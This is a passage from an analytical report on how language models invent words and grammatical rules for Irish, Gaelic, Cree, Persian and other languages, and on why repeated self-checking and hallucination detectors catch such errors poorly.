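At least one word on the list is a real Irish word with the wrong meaning, like *neka* for "mountain". GPT-4o translated "nacelle", the housing for a wind turbine's machinery, as *nascáil*, which means "linkage". The correct term is *naoisil*, which the researchers think may be newer than the model's training data. Other words on the list may be in use without appearing in a dictionary. Irish speakers adapt English words in casual speech and add Irish endings to them on Twitter, much as GPT-4o mini did with *fanaithe*.

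Whether a word follows the rules is even more open to dispute. The researchers accept *simulaíonn*, "simulates", but reject *simuláid*, "simulation", because they say *simul-* is not a possible Irish root. They reject *evólúisian*, "evolution", because Irish has no *v*, yet they give *cileavata* as the correct form of another word.

A third case is *shraitheadh*, in GPT-4o's translation of "so we could sequence them". The researchers class it as an impersonal past-tense verb and call its lenition correct, but according to RTÉ, the impersonal past takes no lenition. The word may still be well formed as a verbal noun, which Irish lenites in phrases such as *iad a thógáil*, "to build them", from *tógáil*. *Iad a shraitheadh* has the same structure. The figures of 71% and 40% are based on one team's judgement of 73 words, and another team might well get different figures.

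### A prompt that invites invention

Castilho and colleagues wanted the models to invent words so they could study how such words are built. They picked texts full of unfamiliar terms and told the models to "translate all words except named entities" and to add no comments. If a model left a word in English, they named the word in a second prompt and asked for the whole translation again.

A human translator who knew no Irish word for "nacelle" might describe the object, keep the English or add a note. The prompts ruled out the last two options and gave the models no way to mark a word as a suggestion. The study does not separate the words that appeared only after the second prompt, so it is impossible to tell how many of the 73 resulted from the pressure of that prompt. An everyday request might produce fewer.

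Research on Welsh suggests that prompt wording matters. In *Assessing the Impact of CLEAR Prompt Engineering on LLM-based Term Extraction* (July 2026), Williams and Cooper had GPT-5 list the legal terms in Welsh exam papers. They ran each of four prompts ten times and looked up the results in a dictionary of educational terms. The dictionary listed 59% of the results from a loosely worded English prompt as legal terms. This rose to 71% with a step-by-step prompt that asked for terms with established definitions and told the model to review its list. The same change in Welsh prompts raised the figure from 61% to 69%.

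The loose prompts also produced terms that were not in the papers and misspellings such as *Hunanynysgi* for *hunanysgogi*, even though the model only had to copy words from the text. These errors were rarer with the structured prompts. The percentages measure invention only indirectly, because a genuine legal term may be missing from the dictionary and some unmatched results were ordinary phrases.

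Pressure from the prompt can't be the whole explanation, however. In *Synthesising a Corpus of Gaelic Traditional Narrative with Cross-Lingual Text Expansion*, Lamb, Han and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o expand English summaries into folktales in Scottish Gaelic, a close relative of Irish. Folktales need few technical terms, and the prompt did not require a translation for every word, but 2.3% of the words in the tales were in neither a large Gaelic dictionary nor a large English one, compared with 0.7% in genuine tales. Further training reduced the figure to 1.3% with 100 of the longest genuine tales and to 1.4% with 384 tales.

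Lamb and colleagues then examined 100 of the flagged words by hand. They classed 68 as nonce words or compounds, meaning one-off inventions, and 8 as misspellings. The other 24 were well-formed Gaelic compounds, plausible dialect forms or names, and so were not errors.

One tale from a further-trained model contained two invented words. It used *maighstir-sgioblaid* for "captain". *Maighstir* means "master", and *sgioblaid* seems to combine the start of *sgiobair*, "skipper", with the end of a word like *trioblaid*, "trouble". Lamb and colleagues attribute this word to subword tokens. They could not explain the other, *shùisg*, used for "spat". Gaelic normally expresses spitting with the verb "make" and a noun, and they knew of no related word ending in *-ùisg*, but they found *shùisg* easy to understand and even onomatopoeic.

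### Confabulation

The Irish study calls its well-formed inventions "confabulations". *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* (2024) explains that in medicine, confabulation is "honest lying", in which a person believes a false memory. In *Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) use the word for false output from language models and argue that such output can have value. In popular hallucination tests, they found that the false answers were more coherent and more like stories than the true ones.

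Castilho and colleagues narrow the term "confabulation" to invented words that are coherent and plausible under Irish word-formation rules. By this definition, *shraitheamar* is a confabulation, while *aknowimid* is only a hallucination. The definition is based on the word's form, so it requires no assumption about what a model believes. Sui and colleagues studied whole answers, so their findings offer little support for the idea that an invented Irish word is valuable.

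Well-formed inventions are harder to catch. A beginner may notice the *k* in *aknowimid*, but *shraitheamar* has the lenition and ending that a textbook teaches. A learner who removes them and looks up *sraith* will find "series", which seems to confirm the translation. A program that checks only spelling patterns will accept the word. A morphological analyser that lists *sraith* only as a noun should reject *shraitheamar*, but it will accept *gaothmhoill* if it lets any two nouns form a compound.

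GPT-4o made fewer errors than GPT-4o mini, mainly because it made fewer obvious ones. It invented 6 ill-formed words and 15 well-formed ones, while GPT-4o mini invented 31 and 21. These numbers are small, and the conditions differed slightly because GPT-4o mini tended to stop partway through long texts, so the researchers gave it the TED talk in three parts.

### Useful coinages or erosion

Irish has long taken words from English and adapted them. A 1959 dictionary translated "zoo" as *gairdín ainmhithe*, "garden of animals", while a 1977 dictionary used *zú*. Irish still lacks some technical terms, and even fluent speakers may struggle with the terminology. Castilho and colleagues ask whether machine-made words could fill some of these gaps. They quote an Irish-language commentator who argues that "broken Irish is better than smart English", because imperfect use is a step towards fluency.

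*LLMs Got Rhythm?* (2026), a study of Greek verse, describes how Claude 4.5 invented *πυραφί*, "fire-coloured", on the model of *χρυσαφί*, "gold-coloured". A program was checking the sound patterns of the verse, and the researchers think its strict requirements pushed models to make up words when no existing word fitted. They regard some of the results as poetic coinages and others as nonsense. Unlike readers of poetry, who expect new words, readers of an article about turbines will assume that its terms are established.

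The opposing worry is that invented words will displace real ones. Castilho and colleagues cite the linguist Tina Hickey, who reports that some people consider replacing Irish words with English loanwords a "detrimental change". They also cite a warning that new speakers, whose Irish follows no particular dialect, could erode parts of the language's vocabulary and grammar. RTÉ fears that flawed machine-written text in public services would "erode and water down" the Irish that people learn and use.

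The examples in the Irish study fit the second view better. Only three of the 36 well-formed words filled a gap in the official terminology, and all but *fótamhicreagraf* have problems. *Micririaltóir*, "microcontroller", uses a word for a person who controls instead of *rialtán*, a control device. *Seanríochtaí*, "old kingdoms", is GPT-4o's name for Archaea, a group of single-celled organisms, and seems to rest on a confusion with "archaic". Many of the other inventions were used where Irish already has a word, such as *blaide* for *lanna*.

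Terminology also has to be consistent. For "wind turbines", GPT-4o mini used both *gaothmhoillí* and *gaothchumhachtaí* in the same article, and GPT-4o produced *turasáin gaoithe*. The established term for a wind turbine is *tuirbín gaoithe*.

There is no evidence yet that speakers have adopted any of these words, and the researchers leave speakers' reactions to future work. Invented words could also spread through training data. Lamb and colleagues generated 1,857 Gaelic tales, about 488,000 words, as possible training material for language models in speech recognition. About 1% of those words, or nearly 5,000, were in neither dictionary, although some will be real words that the dictionaries lack.

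### Newer models

Later tests of Irish and Scottish Gaelic cover newer models, but they measure grammar or overall performance instead of counting invented words. *Irish-BLiMP* (2025) tests whether models and people can pick the correct sentence from a pair. Three native speakers did so 90% of the time. The best model, GPT-5, did 17% worse than fluent speakers according to RTÉ, and open models did little better than chance.

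In *GaelEval*, Devine, Lamb and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 120 multiple-choice questions on Scottish Gaelic grammar and usage. With instructions in Gaelic, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 83.3%, above the 78.1% average of 30 fluent speakers. GPT-4o scored 50.0% and GPT-4o mini 34.2%, where guessing would give 25%. GPT-5 scored 69.2%, but the later GPT-5.2 scored only 43.3%. Human scores also varied. The questions favour formal grammar, and advanced speakers, most of whom first encountered Gaelic as adults, scored 82.6%, compared with 70.9% for those who had grown up with it.

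Rankings for Irish have also changed quickly. Údarás na Gaeltachta's *Irish-language AI leaderboard adds four new models, including Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) ranked Gemini 3 Flash first at the end of June, ahead of the larger Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 had dropped from second to sixth in a month.

These results make it plausible that newer models invent fewer words, but don't establish it, because a multiple-choice question supplies the correct form and the model only has to recognise it. In one of the Gaelic questions, for example, the model has to pick *an fhuil*, "the blood", from four options. When translating, a model has to produce the word itself, and GPT-4o invented *shraitheamar* while translating.

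## Grammar questions about 2,660 languages: the World Atlas test

Most of the errors in the Cree books and the Irish translations concern individual words. To measure how often models get a language's grammar wrong, researchers need correct answers for many languages. One source is the World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS), the database that lists Plains Cree among the languages whose descriptive words behave as verbs. According to WALS Online (2013), a team of 55 authors gathered its data from reference grammars and other descriptions. WALS covers 192 features, such as the size of the consonant inventory and the order of adjective and noun, in 2,660 languages. Each of its 76,475 data points gives the value of one feature in one language.

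*Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen and colleagues, February 2026) turned the database into a multiple-choice test. GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B all did better than random guessing but worse than the majority baseline.

### From a database entry to a question

Each WALS feature has a fixed list of values. In Brown's *Hand and Arm*, the two values are one word for both body parts and a separate word for each. English has separate words, and so does Ngawun, an Australian language with *marl* for "hand" and *palkal* for "arm". Arčon and colleagues turned the feature into a question about how a given language expresses the two concepts, with Brown's values as the options. They asked it about all 617 languages for which WALS has an answer.

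Some labels needed rewriting first. For example, "NegSOV", a value of a feature about negation, became "Negative word before the subject, object, and verb". The models answered without outside sources or worked examples. The prompt ended with the instruction "Answer with one of the options only. Do not explain."

### Beating chance but losing to the baseline

| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 0.539 |
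| GPT-4o | 0.367 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.265 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.246 |
| Random choice | 0.234 |

A single feature shows how a model can score between the two baselines. Dryer's *Order of Adjective and Noun* sorts 1,367 languages into four categories: 879 put the noun first, 373 put the adjective first, 110 have no dominant order and 5 belong to a rare fourth category.

| Way of answering | Expected correct answers | Accuracy |
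|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 342 | 25% |
| Always give the English order, adjective first | 373 | 27% |
| Know the answer for 40% of languages, choose at random for the rest | 752 | 55% |
| Always answer "noun first" | 879 | 64% |

Always giving the English order scores above chance, even with no knowledge of the other languages. A model that can answer 40% of the questions without guessing still scores below the baseline, because it guesses at random on the rest, where "noun first" would more often be right. It would have to answer 52% without guessing to match the baseline.

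The same arithmetic gives a rough reading of the overall scores. If a model knew a share k of the answers on every feature and chose at random otherwise, its average accuracy would be k + (1 − k) × 0.234. GPT-4o's score corresponds to a k of 17%, Llama's to 4% and Gemma's to less than 2%. Real models don't guess at random, so these figures are only illustrative. Still, Arčon and colleagues describe all three models as well above chance, which is too strong a description of Gemma's score.

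The majority baseline has an advantage over the models because it takes the most common answer from the answer key. The averages also give every feature equal weight, so a question about writing systems, which covers six languages, counts as much as the one about adjectives. With six languages and five options, at least two languages must share an answer, so the baseline scores at least 33% on that question. But such small features don't explain the result, because the models still fell short of the baseline in every area of grammar when Arčon and colleagues gave more weight to features with more languages.

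### Digital presence

WALS has an average of only 29 features per language, too few to compare most languages individually. Arčon and colleagues therefore compared individual languages within a sample of 100 that the WALS editors chose to represent many families and regions. Each language in the sample has between 95 and 159 features.

| Model | Highest score | Score for English | Lowest score | Correlation with digital status |
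|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Hebrew, 0.702 | 0.698 | Maricopa, 0.254 | 0.734 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | French, 0.513 | 0.503 | Kayardild, 0.167 | 0.710 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Spanish, 0.429 | 0.392 | Kutenai, 0.136 | 0.598 |

Digital status is a scale from 0 to 5 of how much text and annotated data a language has. Bora, a language of the Amazon, is at level 0, Navajo is at level 1 and Spanish is at level 5. The last column gives the rank correlation between digital status and accuracy, which would be 1 if accuracy always rose with status. The correlation is strong, with exceptions such as Hebrew, which is GPT-4o's best language despite being only at level 3.

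Across all the languages in WALS, the correlation for GPT-4o drops to 0.227. One reason is that a score based on a handful of features depends largely on luck. Another is that 2,191 of the 2,485 rated languages are at level 0, so most of them have the same rating.

Arčon and colleagues also tested eight possible predictors of the models' accuracy on each language in the 100-language sample. They trained a classifier to sort the languages into high, middle and low accuracy groups, and checked which predictors it relied on. For all three models, the number of Wikipedia articles in the language mattered most, followed by digital status and similarity to English. Language family mattered least. These associations don't show how the models learned about each language. A language with a large Wikipedia probably also has more textbooks, grammar pages and learners' forums, and a model could learn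 rules from writing about a language as well as from text in it.

The role of English is harder to interpret. Arčon and colleagues measured similarity with lang2vec, which represents each language as a list of features. *Untangling the Influence of Typology, Data and Model Architecture* (2025) notes that the database behind these lists draws heavily on WALS. A language close to English by this measure therefore tends to share English's WALS answers. A model that answered every question as if it were about English would do well on such a language without knowing anything about it.

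The languages at the bottom of the table are low-resource, but not under-documented. WALS can list 95 or more features of Maricopa, a language of Arizona, only because linguists have described it in detail. The answers exist in print, but GPT-4o did not reproduce them. A language that nobody has described has no answer key, so this kind of test can't measure how often models are wrong about it.

### Sounds, words and syntax

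Accuracy was highest on the lexicon and verbal categories, and lowest on phonology, sign languages and nominal syntax, which includes how a language joins two nouns with "and". Because these scores partly reflect how easy the questions are, Arčon and colleagues also calculated how far each score fell below the majority baseline, as a proportion of that baseline. GPT-4o's shortfall was 3% for nominal categories such as the plural, 14% for morphology, 47% for nominal syntax and 59% for sign languages.

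The lexicon questions concern how a language divides up meanings, as in "Hand and Arm", so the good result there does not mean that models know the words themselves. A model could correctly answer that Ngawun has separate words for "hand" and "arm" and then invent both of them.

The answer options may partly explain the poor result for phonology. The question about consonants offers "Small", "Moderately small", "Average", "Moderately large" and "Large", but the example prompt does not give the number of consonants each label covers. A model might list every consonant in a language correctly and still choose the wrong label.

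Arčon and colleagues also checked whether models do better on topics that people write about more. GPT-4o's accuracy in an area of grammar correlated with the average number of Google results for that area's features (0.715). The correlation was 0.571 for Gemma and almost zero for Llama (0.045). This is weak evidence because each correlation is based on only nine areas.

### Forced answers

The test does not measure how often GPT-4o would invent a rule in a free answer. The prompt did not offer "don't know", so a model with no information about Imonda, a language of Papua New Guinea, still had to choose an option. Some wrong answers may therefore be forced guesses rather than invented rules. If a learner instead asked a model to describe Imonda nouns, the model could express doubt or leave out details it had no information about. It could also make errors that the test prevents, such as describing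 a category that is not among the options. The rate of false claims could therefore be lower or higher in free answers than in the test.

Hus and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *A RAG Approach for Typological Database Completion*, did let a model abstain. They asked 952 questions about five low-resource languages, including Mizo and Kalamang, and allowed the answers "IDK" ("I don't know") and "?", the latter for features that a grammar leaves unclear. The paper names the model as GPT-4o in one place and GPT-4o mini in another. Without grammar pages in the prompt, the model got 176 answers right, or 18%, whereas always answering that the feature was absent would have scored 52%. Guessing would be unlikely to score that low, so the model may often have declined to answer, but the paper doesn't report how often. With grammar pages, it answered "IDK" only 36 times.

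Adding a "don't know" option to the WALS test would not cleanly measure what models know, either. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* that an extra option can lead models to decline questions they can answer. Researchers would need to compare several versions of the prompt, including one that allows free-form answers.

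### Gaps and disputes in the answer key

WALS has values for about 15% of the 510,720 possible combinations of language and feature. Arčon and colleagues asked only questions whose answers are recorded in WALS, so the gaps don't cause grading errors, but they do mean that a few well-described languages supply a large share of the questions.

Some of the recorded values are also wrong. The 2013 edition of WALS corrected a number of coding errors, and Yang, Hammerly and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Agents as Computational Typologists* that a small percentage of the values in such databases are inaccurate. Random errors would lower both the majority baseline and the models' scores, so they are unlikely to explain the gap between the two.

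The categories are open to dispute. In *The Past, Present, and Future of Typological Databases in NLP* (2023), Baylor, Ploeger and Bjerva object that WALS typically gives a language one absolute value even where usage varies. French, for example, puts *blanche* ("white") after *maison* ("house") but *petite* ("small") before it. WALS has a value for "no dominant order", but a coder must still decide when one order is dominant, and a model could describe both French patterns correctly and still give a different label from the coder's.

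GPT-4o got 30% of the English questions wrong and Gemma got 61% wrong. Both were trained on a vast amount of text about English grammar, so missing information is very unlikely to be the reason. Unfamiliar terms, disputed categories and the rule against explaining answers probably all contributed, and they would lower the scores for other languages too. The drop in GPT-4o's accuracy from 0.698 on English to 0.254 on Maricopa is therefore better evidence of missing knowledge than its low average.

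WALS is freely available online, so the models may have seen the answers in training. Arčon and colleagues argue that direct recall is unlikely to be a major factor, because the scores are low.

### Newer models

Arčon and colleagues present GPT-4o as representative of the state of the art, but OpenAI released it in May 2024, almost two years before their results appeared. Two studies from autumn 2026 tested newer models with other databases.

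Wang, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Typological Feature Prediction with Large Language Models*, asked models 1,200 yes-or-no questions from a collection that combines WALS with other databases. The models received only basic facts about each language, such as its name, family and region. Answers were scored by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives "yes" and "no" equal weight however common each is. GPT-5.5 scored 0.661, barely above the majority baseline of 0.653. Gemma-4-31B scored 0.521 and the older Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.465, both below the 0.568 for random answers drawn in proportion to each value's frequency.

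GPT-5.5 scored well above the baseline on morphology (0.602 against 0.427) and slightly above it on syntax (0.607 against 0.565). It scored below the baseline on questions about which sounds a language has (0.653 against 0.730), so sounds were a weak area for this model too.

Wang and colleagues divided the languages into thirds by how many features the databases record for them, which reflects documentation more than the amount of digital text. GPT-5.5 scored 0.693 on the best-documented third, above the baseline of 0.659, and 0.622 on the least-documented third, slightly below the baseline of 0.637. These differences are small for groups of 400 questions. GPT-5.5's overall score rose to 0.885 when the prompt also included known features of the language and of related and neighbouring languages, so its main problem was missing information.

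*Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (Zhang, Aycock and Miyao, 2026) reports higher scores using a newer database, Grambank. Given only a language's name and a question, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 82.6% correctly, against a majority baseline of 60.5%. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 scored about 75% and 73%. These scores can't be compared with GPT-4o's 36.7% because the tests are too different. Zhang and colleagues used 22 features that they judged to be visible in ordinary sentences, each with only a few options. Their 195 languages all have translated texts in standard collections, which most of the languages in WALS probably lack.

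The advantage disappeared for less familiar languages. Zhang and colleagues picked 24 languages, including Burushaski and Nuer, that none of the three models could reliably identify from sample sentences. They then asked the two open models about all 195 Grambank features. Given only the language's name, Gemma 4 scored 72.9% and Qwen3.6 68.3%, both below the baseline of 74.8%. The models tended to give an unfamiliar language the grammar that most languages have. Where the language had something other than the most common value, they were right only 41.0% and 46.6% of the time. Random guessing would have done better, since most of these questions have two options.

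Another experiment gives more direct evidence that models carry over patterns from other languages. Zhang and colleagues disguised 127 languages with a cipher and showed the models sentences with translations. The translations made the models more likely to describe the hidden language as having the grammar of the translation language, by 20 percentage points for Gemma 4 and 14 for Qwen3.6, but no more likely to answer correctly. With Japanese translations, Gemma 4 classified 74% of the languages that don't put the verb last as verb-final, compared with 15% without translations. This error is harder to notice with English translations, because copying English gives the right answer on 62% of the questions.

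## Asking the same model again: why confirmation proves little

A learner who gets a Cree or Irish word from a chatbot and has no dictionary might try to check it by repeating the request to see whether the same word comes back, asking the chatbot what the word means, or asking whether it is correct. Each method uses the model's second answer as evidence about its first, and that evidence is often weak.

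### The same request twice

Arppe's report on the Cree books sold on Amazon includes transcripts from ChatGPT (the free 4o mini version, October 2024). Two of the requests are nearly the same. One was for the ten most common Cree verbs, with definitions and example sentences, and the other was for the ten most common verbs in Plains Cree. The answers list the same ten English meanings and share nine Cree forms, but two of those forms have different meanings in the two answers. In response to another request, for ten common adjectives, ChatGPT gave three of the forms new meanings.

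| Form | First verb list | Second verb list | Adjective list |
|---|---|---|---|
| *mīcisow* | eat | eat | good |
| *kīhkīw* | sing | sing | big |
| *nīhithaw* | sleep | sleep | happy |
| *nōhkom* | speak | speak | – |
| *wapahtam* | see | see | – |
| *pāhkwesihk* | walk | walk | – |
| *kīwē* | go home | go home | – |
| *pākwāhk* | run | play | – |
| *mīhkwā* | play | come | – |

Repeating the request exposes some errors. When a model gives *pākwāhk* as the everyday Cree verb for both running and playing, even a learner who knows no Cree can see that at least one answer is probably wrong.

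But ChatGPT translated *nōhkom* as "speak" both times, which is wrong. According to apihtawikosisan's *cree kinship terms* (2011), a guide by the Métis writer Chelsea Vowel, *nôhkom* means "my grandmother" and *kôhkom* means "your grandmother". (*Ō* and *ô* are two ways of writing the same long vowel.) Spoken Cree's *Moose and Swampy Cree Dictionary*, which covers two other dialects, lists *nôhkom-* under the noun *ôhkoma*, "his / her grandmother". ChatGPT's example sentence for "I speak in Cree", *Nōhkom kīkway*, combines the words for "my grandmother" and "something".

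The adjective list, by contrast, gives *mīcisow* as "good", although the word does mean "eat". A learner who discarded every form whose meaning changed would lose this correct word and keep *nōhkom*.

Some contradictions appear within a single answer, where a careful reader would catch them without asking the model again. The index to the first verb list gives *nīhithaw* for both "sleep" and "you", and *kîsikā* for both "home" and "night". In the example sentences for the adjectives, *oskâpêk* is used for a bear, a mouse and a fruit.

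Arppe also asked what the verb *wapahtam* means, and ChatGPT answered "to see" or "to look", which matches both verb lists. The report does not record whether the requests were made in the same chat. If they were, ChatGPT could have been repeating its earlier answers. A later answer about nouns hints that they were, because it reuses the adjective meanings in sentences such as *Sipihk mīcisow*, "The river is good".

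### What a "yes" is worth

Suppose a model confirms true claims with probability a and false claims with probability b. By Bayes' rule, a "yes" changes the odds that a claim is true as follows:

odds after = odds before × a/b

Suppose a word pair has a 0.30 chance of being right, so its odds are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. If the model confirms 95% of true claims and 85% of false ones, the ratio of these rates, a/b, is 1.12. A confirmation then raises the odds to 0.48 and the probability to 0.32, which gives the learner almost no evidence that the pair is right. If the model confirmed only 20% of false claims, a confirmation would raise the probability to 0.67.

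A "no" is more informative with the original rates. It multiplies the odds by (1 − a)/(1 − b), or one third, which lowers the probability from 0.30 to 0.125. But only 12% of such claims would get a "no" from this model.

Asking many times adds little evidence because every answer comes from the same trained model. If training left it with a strong association between *nōhkom* and "speak", each new question will probably trigger it again. If each answer were independent evidence, ten confirmations would raise the probability to 0.57, and 28 would raise it past 0.90.

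A small change to the example shows how much this matters. Suppose the model always confirms 80% of false claims, and confirms each of the rest a quarter of the time. Suppose it also always confirms 90% of true claims, and confirms the others half the time. The averages for a single question are still 0.85 and 0.95, but repetition now adds almost nothing:

| Confirmations in a row | Probability if answers are independent | Probability if the model always confirms most claims |
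|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| 28 | 0.91 | 0.33 |

Asking a model again filters out only the claims it confirms inconsistently. If it confirms a false claim every time, repetition can't distinguish that claim from a true one it confirms just as consistently. The same concern applies to AutoTypologist, a system for extracting facts from reference grammars that uses one model both to answer questions and to audit the answers.

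### Translating a word back

The numbers above are invented, but a study of GPT-3 allows a similar calculation with real ones. Nguyen and Anderson tested text-davinci-002 on 1,419 language varieties in *Do All Minority Languages Look the Same to GPT-3?* (June 2023). They asked the model for the words for "eye", "fire", "sun", "moon" and "water" in each variety, then asked it what each of its answers meant, a step called back-translation.

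GPT-3 gave *lua* as the Hawaiian word for "moon". The correct word is *mahina*, and *lua* is Portuguese for "moon". Back-translation revealed the error, because GPT-3 then translated *lua* as "two".

Wrong words often passed, though. GPT-3 translated 1,530 of 7,095 words back to the original meaning, in total across the published counts. It got only 366 answers right in one direction of translation and 481 in the other. Even using the higher figure, at least 1,049 of the 1,530 confirmed words (69%) were wrong.

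Back-translation was still informative. If every correct word passed, a is 1 and b is about 0.16, so passing multiplied the odds that a word was correct by about six. But at most 7% of all the words were correct, so a word that passed had at most a 31% chance of being correct.

Nguyen and Anderson found that many of the wrong words were real words from another language. GPT-3 tended to give Indonesian words for other Austronesian languages and Swahili words for other Niger-Congo languages. Such a word can easily pass a second check by the same model, because the model may apply the word's Indonesian or Swahili meaning to the language in question.

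GPT-3's denials were unreliable too. When asked which language a word belonged to, it assigned most words from the Pama-Nyungan languages of Australia to Dinka, a language of South Sudan. Other answers included Lua, a programming language, and Sindarin, a language from Tolkien's fiction. In 40 cases its answer was that the word did not exist.

The paper does not give the languages of those 40 words, or how many came from the published word lists and how many were GPT-3's own translations, some of which may not have been real words. Forty is few among thousands of questions, but someone who used a model to clean up a word list and deleted whatever it rejected could lose real words that few other sources record.

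### Invented Persian idioms

The best figures on how often newer models accept invented expressions come from Persian. *FFE-HALLU* (Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) tested six models on 200 false idioms and proverbs. Persian has good dictionaries and many speakers, so the researchers could be fairly sure which expressions exist.

The researchers invented some expressions by altering real ones. They changed "The moon won't stay behind the clouds" to "The sun won't stay behind the clouds", and swapped the two halves of "A wise enemy is better than a foolish friend". GPT-4o drafted others that copied the structure of proverbs or used familiar cultural references. Native speakers confirmed that none of the invented expressions appeared in dictionaries or natural usage. The researchers then asked each model about every expression twice, once whether it was fake and once whether it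 was real.

| Model | Accepted as real when asked "Is it fake?" | Accepted as real when asked "Is it real?" | Same verdict both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.5% | 7.5% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37.0% | 4.5% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.5% | 2.5% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.0% | 3.5% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.5% | 45.0% | 63.5% |
| Gemma3-27B | 94.5% | 72.0% | 75.5% |

The wording of the question made a large difference. DeepSeek-V3 mostly answered "no" both when asked whether an expression was fake and when asked whether it was real, so it often contradicted itself. However, the paper's appendix prints the two prompts with their names swapped. If the appendix is right, the columns should be swapped too, and DeepSeek-V3 mostly answered "yes" to both questions. That would still mean its answer depended heavily on the wording.

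The acceptance rates are values of b, the probability that a model accepts an invented idiom. The test included no real idioms, so it gives no value for a, the probability that a model accepts a real one, and a model that rejected everything would have a perfect score. How much a confirmation raises the probability that an idiom is real depends on the model. If a were 0.95 for every model, acceptance by GPT-4.1 would raise that probability from 0.30 to 0.84 or 0.65, depending on the wording, while acceptance by Gemma would raise it to 0.36 at most.

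The models were judging idioms invented by people or by GPT-4o, so this did not test whether a model would reaffirm its own inventions. In another part of the study, the models had to produce an idiom for a given meaning. When the definitions came from a dictionary, Qwen3-235B gave a literal phrase or an invented idiom 69.5% of the time, although it had rejected most of the false idioms it was shown. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 15% of the time, yet it had accepted many false idioms.

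Hosseini and colleagues conclude that a model that is good at producing idioms is not necessarily good at checking them. This is a reasonable argument for self-checking, since a model may reject words it would have produced itself. But Qwen3-235B may also have rejected many real idioms, and the test could not detect that.

### Made-up constructions in English

Consistency can also make a false grammatical analysis look sound. In *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*, Dunn and Eida (2025) made up five names for grammatical constructions (patterns that link a form with a meaning, such as the passive), including the "Pristine Exemplar construction" and the "Reverted Focus construction". They gave GPT-4 one of the names, an example sentence and six more sentences, and told it to pick the three that were instances of the construction.

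All the sentences in a prompt had the same basic clause pattern, so there was no real difference to find. In one set, for example, every sentence was a passive. The researchers ran 100 prompts for each combination of five names and five clause patterns, and checked whether GPT-4 kept grouping the same sentences together. They report consistency between 90.3% and 94.5%, whatever the name or example. In their view, GPT-4 had hallucinated stable constructions, and a linguist who had proposed one of them would have seen the proposal confirmed.

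The percentages are hard to interpret because a pair of sentences must appear together at least twice to show any inconsistency, and few pairs did. Six sentences form 15 pairs, so 100 prompts contain 1,500 pairs, but each set of 100 sentences has 4,950 possible pairs. If the sentences were drawn at random, most pairs never appeared together, and about 86% of those that did appeared only once.

The paper gives no random baseline and does not say how the researchers treated pairs that appeared only once. If they counted those pairs as consistent, random sorting would score about 94% to 97%, at least as high as GPT-4's results. If they counted only pairs that recurred, random sorting would score about 76%, and GPT-4 really was consistent.

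Dunn and Eida's second experiment used the small model Pythia 1.4B. A clustering program split each set of sentences into two groups according to the model's internal representations. A classifier then learned to predict the groups, scoring 0.93 to 0.99 out of 1. High scores are unsurprising, since the classifier only had to recover a boundary that the clustering program had drawn in the same data. The result supports their warning that such tests can confirm a false hypothesis, but it is weaker evidence that the model had learned a false construction.

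GPT-4 more clearly tended to go along with the prompt. It answered that no sentence matched in only a handful of 2,500 prompts. In one of those cases, it explained what was missing, including a possessive pronoun as subject after a verb such as "knew", and so defined a construction that did not exist. The instruction to output three sentences made it more likely to comply, just as a request for Cree adjectives makes a model more likely to produce some.

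English speakers can judge the groups for themselves. GPT-4's answers put two passive sentences about arrests into different groups, although they have the same structure. Someone who got a similar analysis of an under-documented language would see a technical name, an example and a consistent pattern of answers, but might have no speaker to consult.

### Comparing many answers

Several programs automate the idea of asking again. The best known is SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023. It assumes that a model's answers will stay the same when it knows a fact and vary when it is making something up. One version works as follows:

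1. The program records the model's most likely answer to a question.
2. It asks the same question many more times, with a setting that makes the answers more varied.
3. It measures how improbable the first answer is, given the wording of the others. A high value marks the answer as suspect.

Semantic entropy, a related method, compares meanings instead of wording. It sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning, adds up the probability P of each group, and calculates

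H = −Σ P log P

H, the entropy of the answers, is 0.69 if they are split evenly between two meanings and zero if they all agree. A model that gives the invented word *dorvik* for "river" in Tolmic 20 times out of 20 gets zero, the same as if it had given the correct word, *neka*, every time.

Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, tested both methods in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. They also tested detectors trained to recognise errors from a model's internal activity. They used four Mistral and Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

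The table gives the detectors' average AUROC scores for questions about capitals, such as the capital of a county. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

| | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 77% | 64% | 32% | 28% | 26% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
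| Detector trained on internal activity | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

The models' answers got much worse in the lower-resource languages, while the detectors got only somewhat worse. Datta and colleagues therefore call the detectors relatively robust. They measure this as the logarithm of the ratio of the drop in accuracy to the drop in AUROC.

That comparison makes the detectors look better than they are, because accuracy can fall to zero but a detector that scores 0.5 is no better than chance. From English to Bengali, SelfCheckGPT lost about a third of its margin over chance on questions about capitals, while accuracy fell by almost two thirds. On multiple-choice science questions, the detector and the models each lost about half of their margin over guessing. SelfCheckGPT scored 0.59 on these questions in English and 0.54 in Hindi and Bengali.

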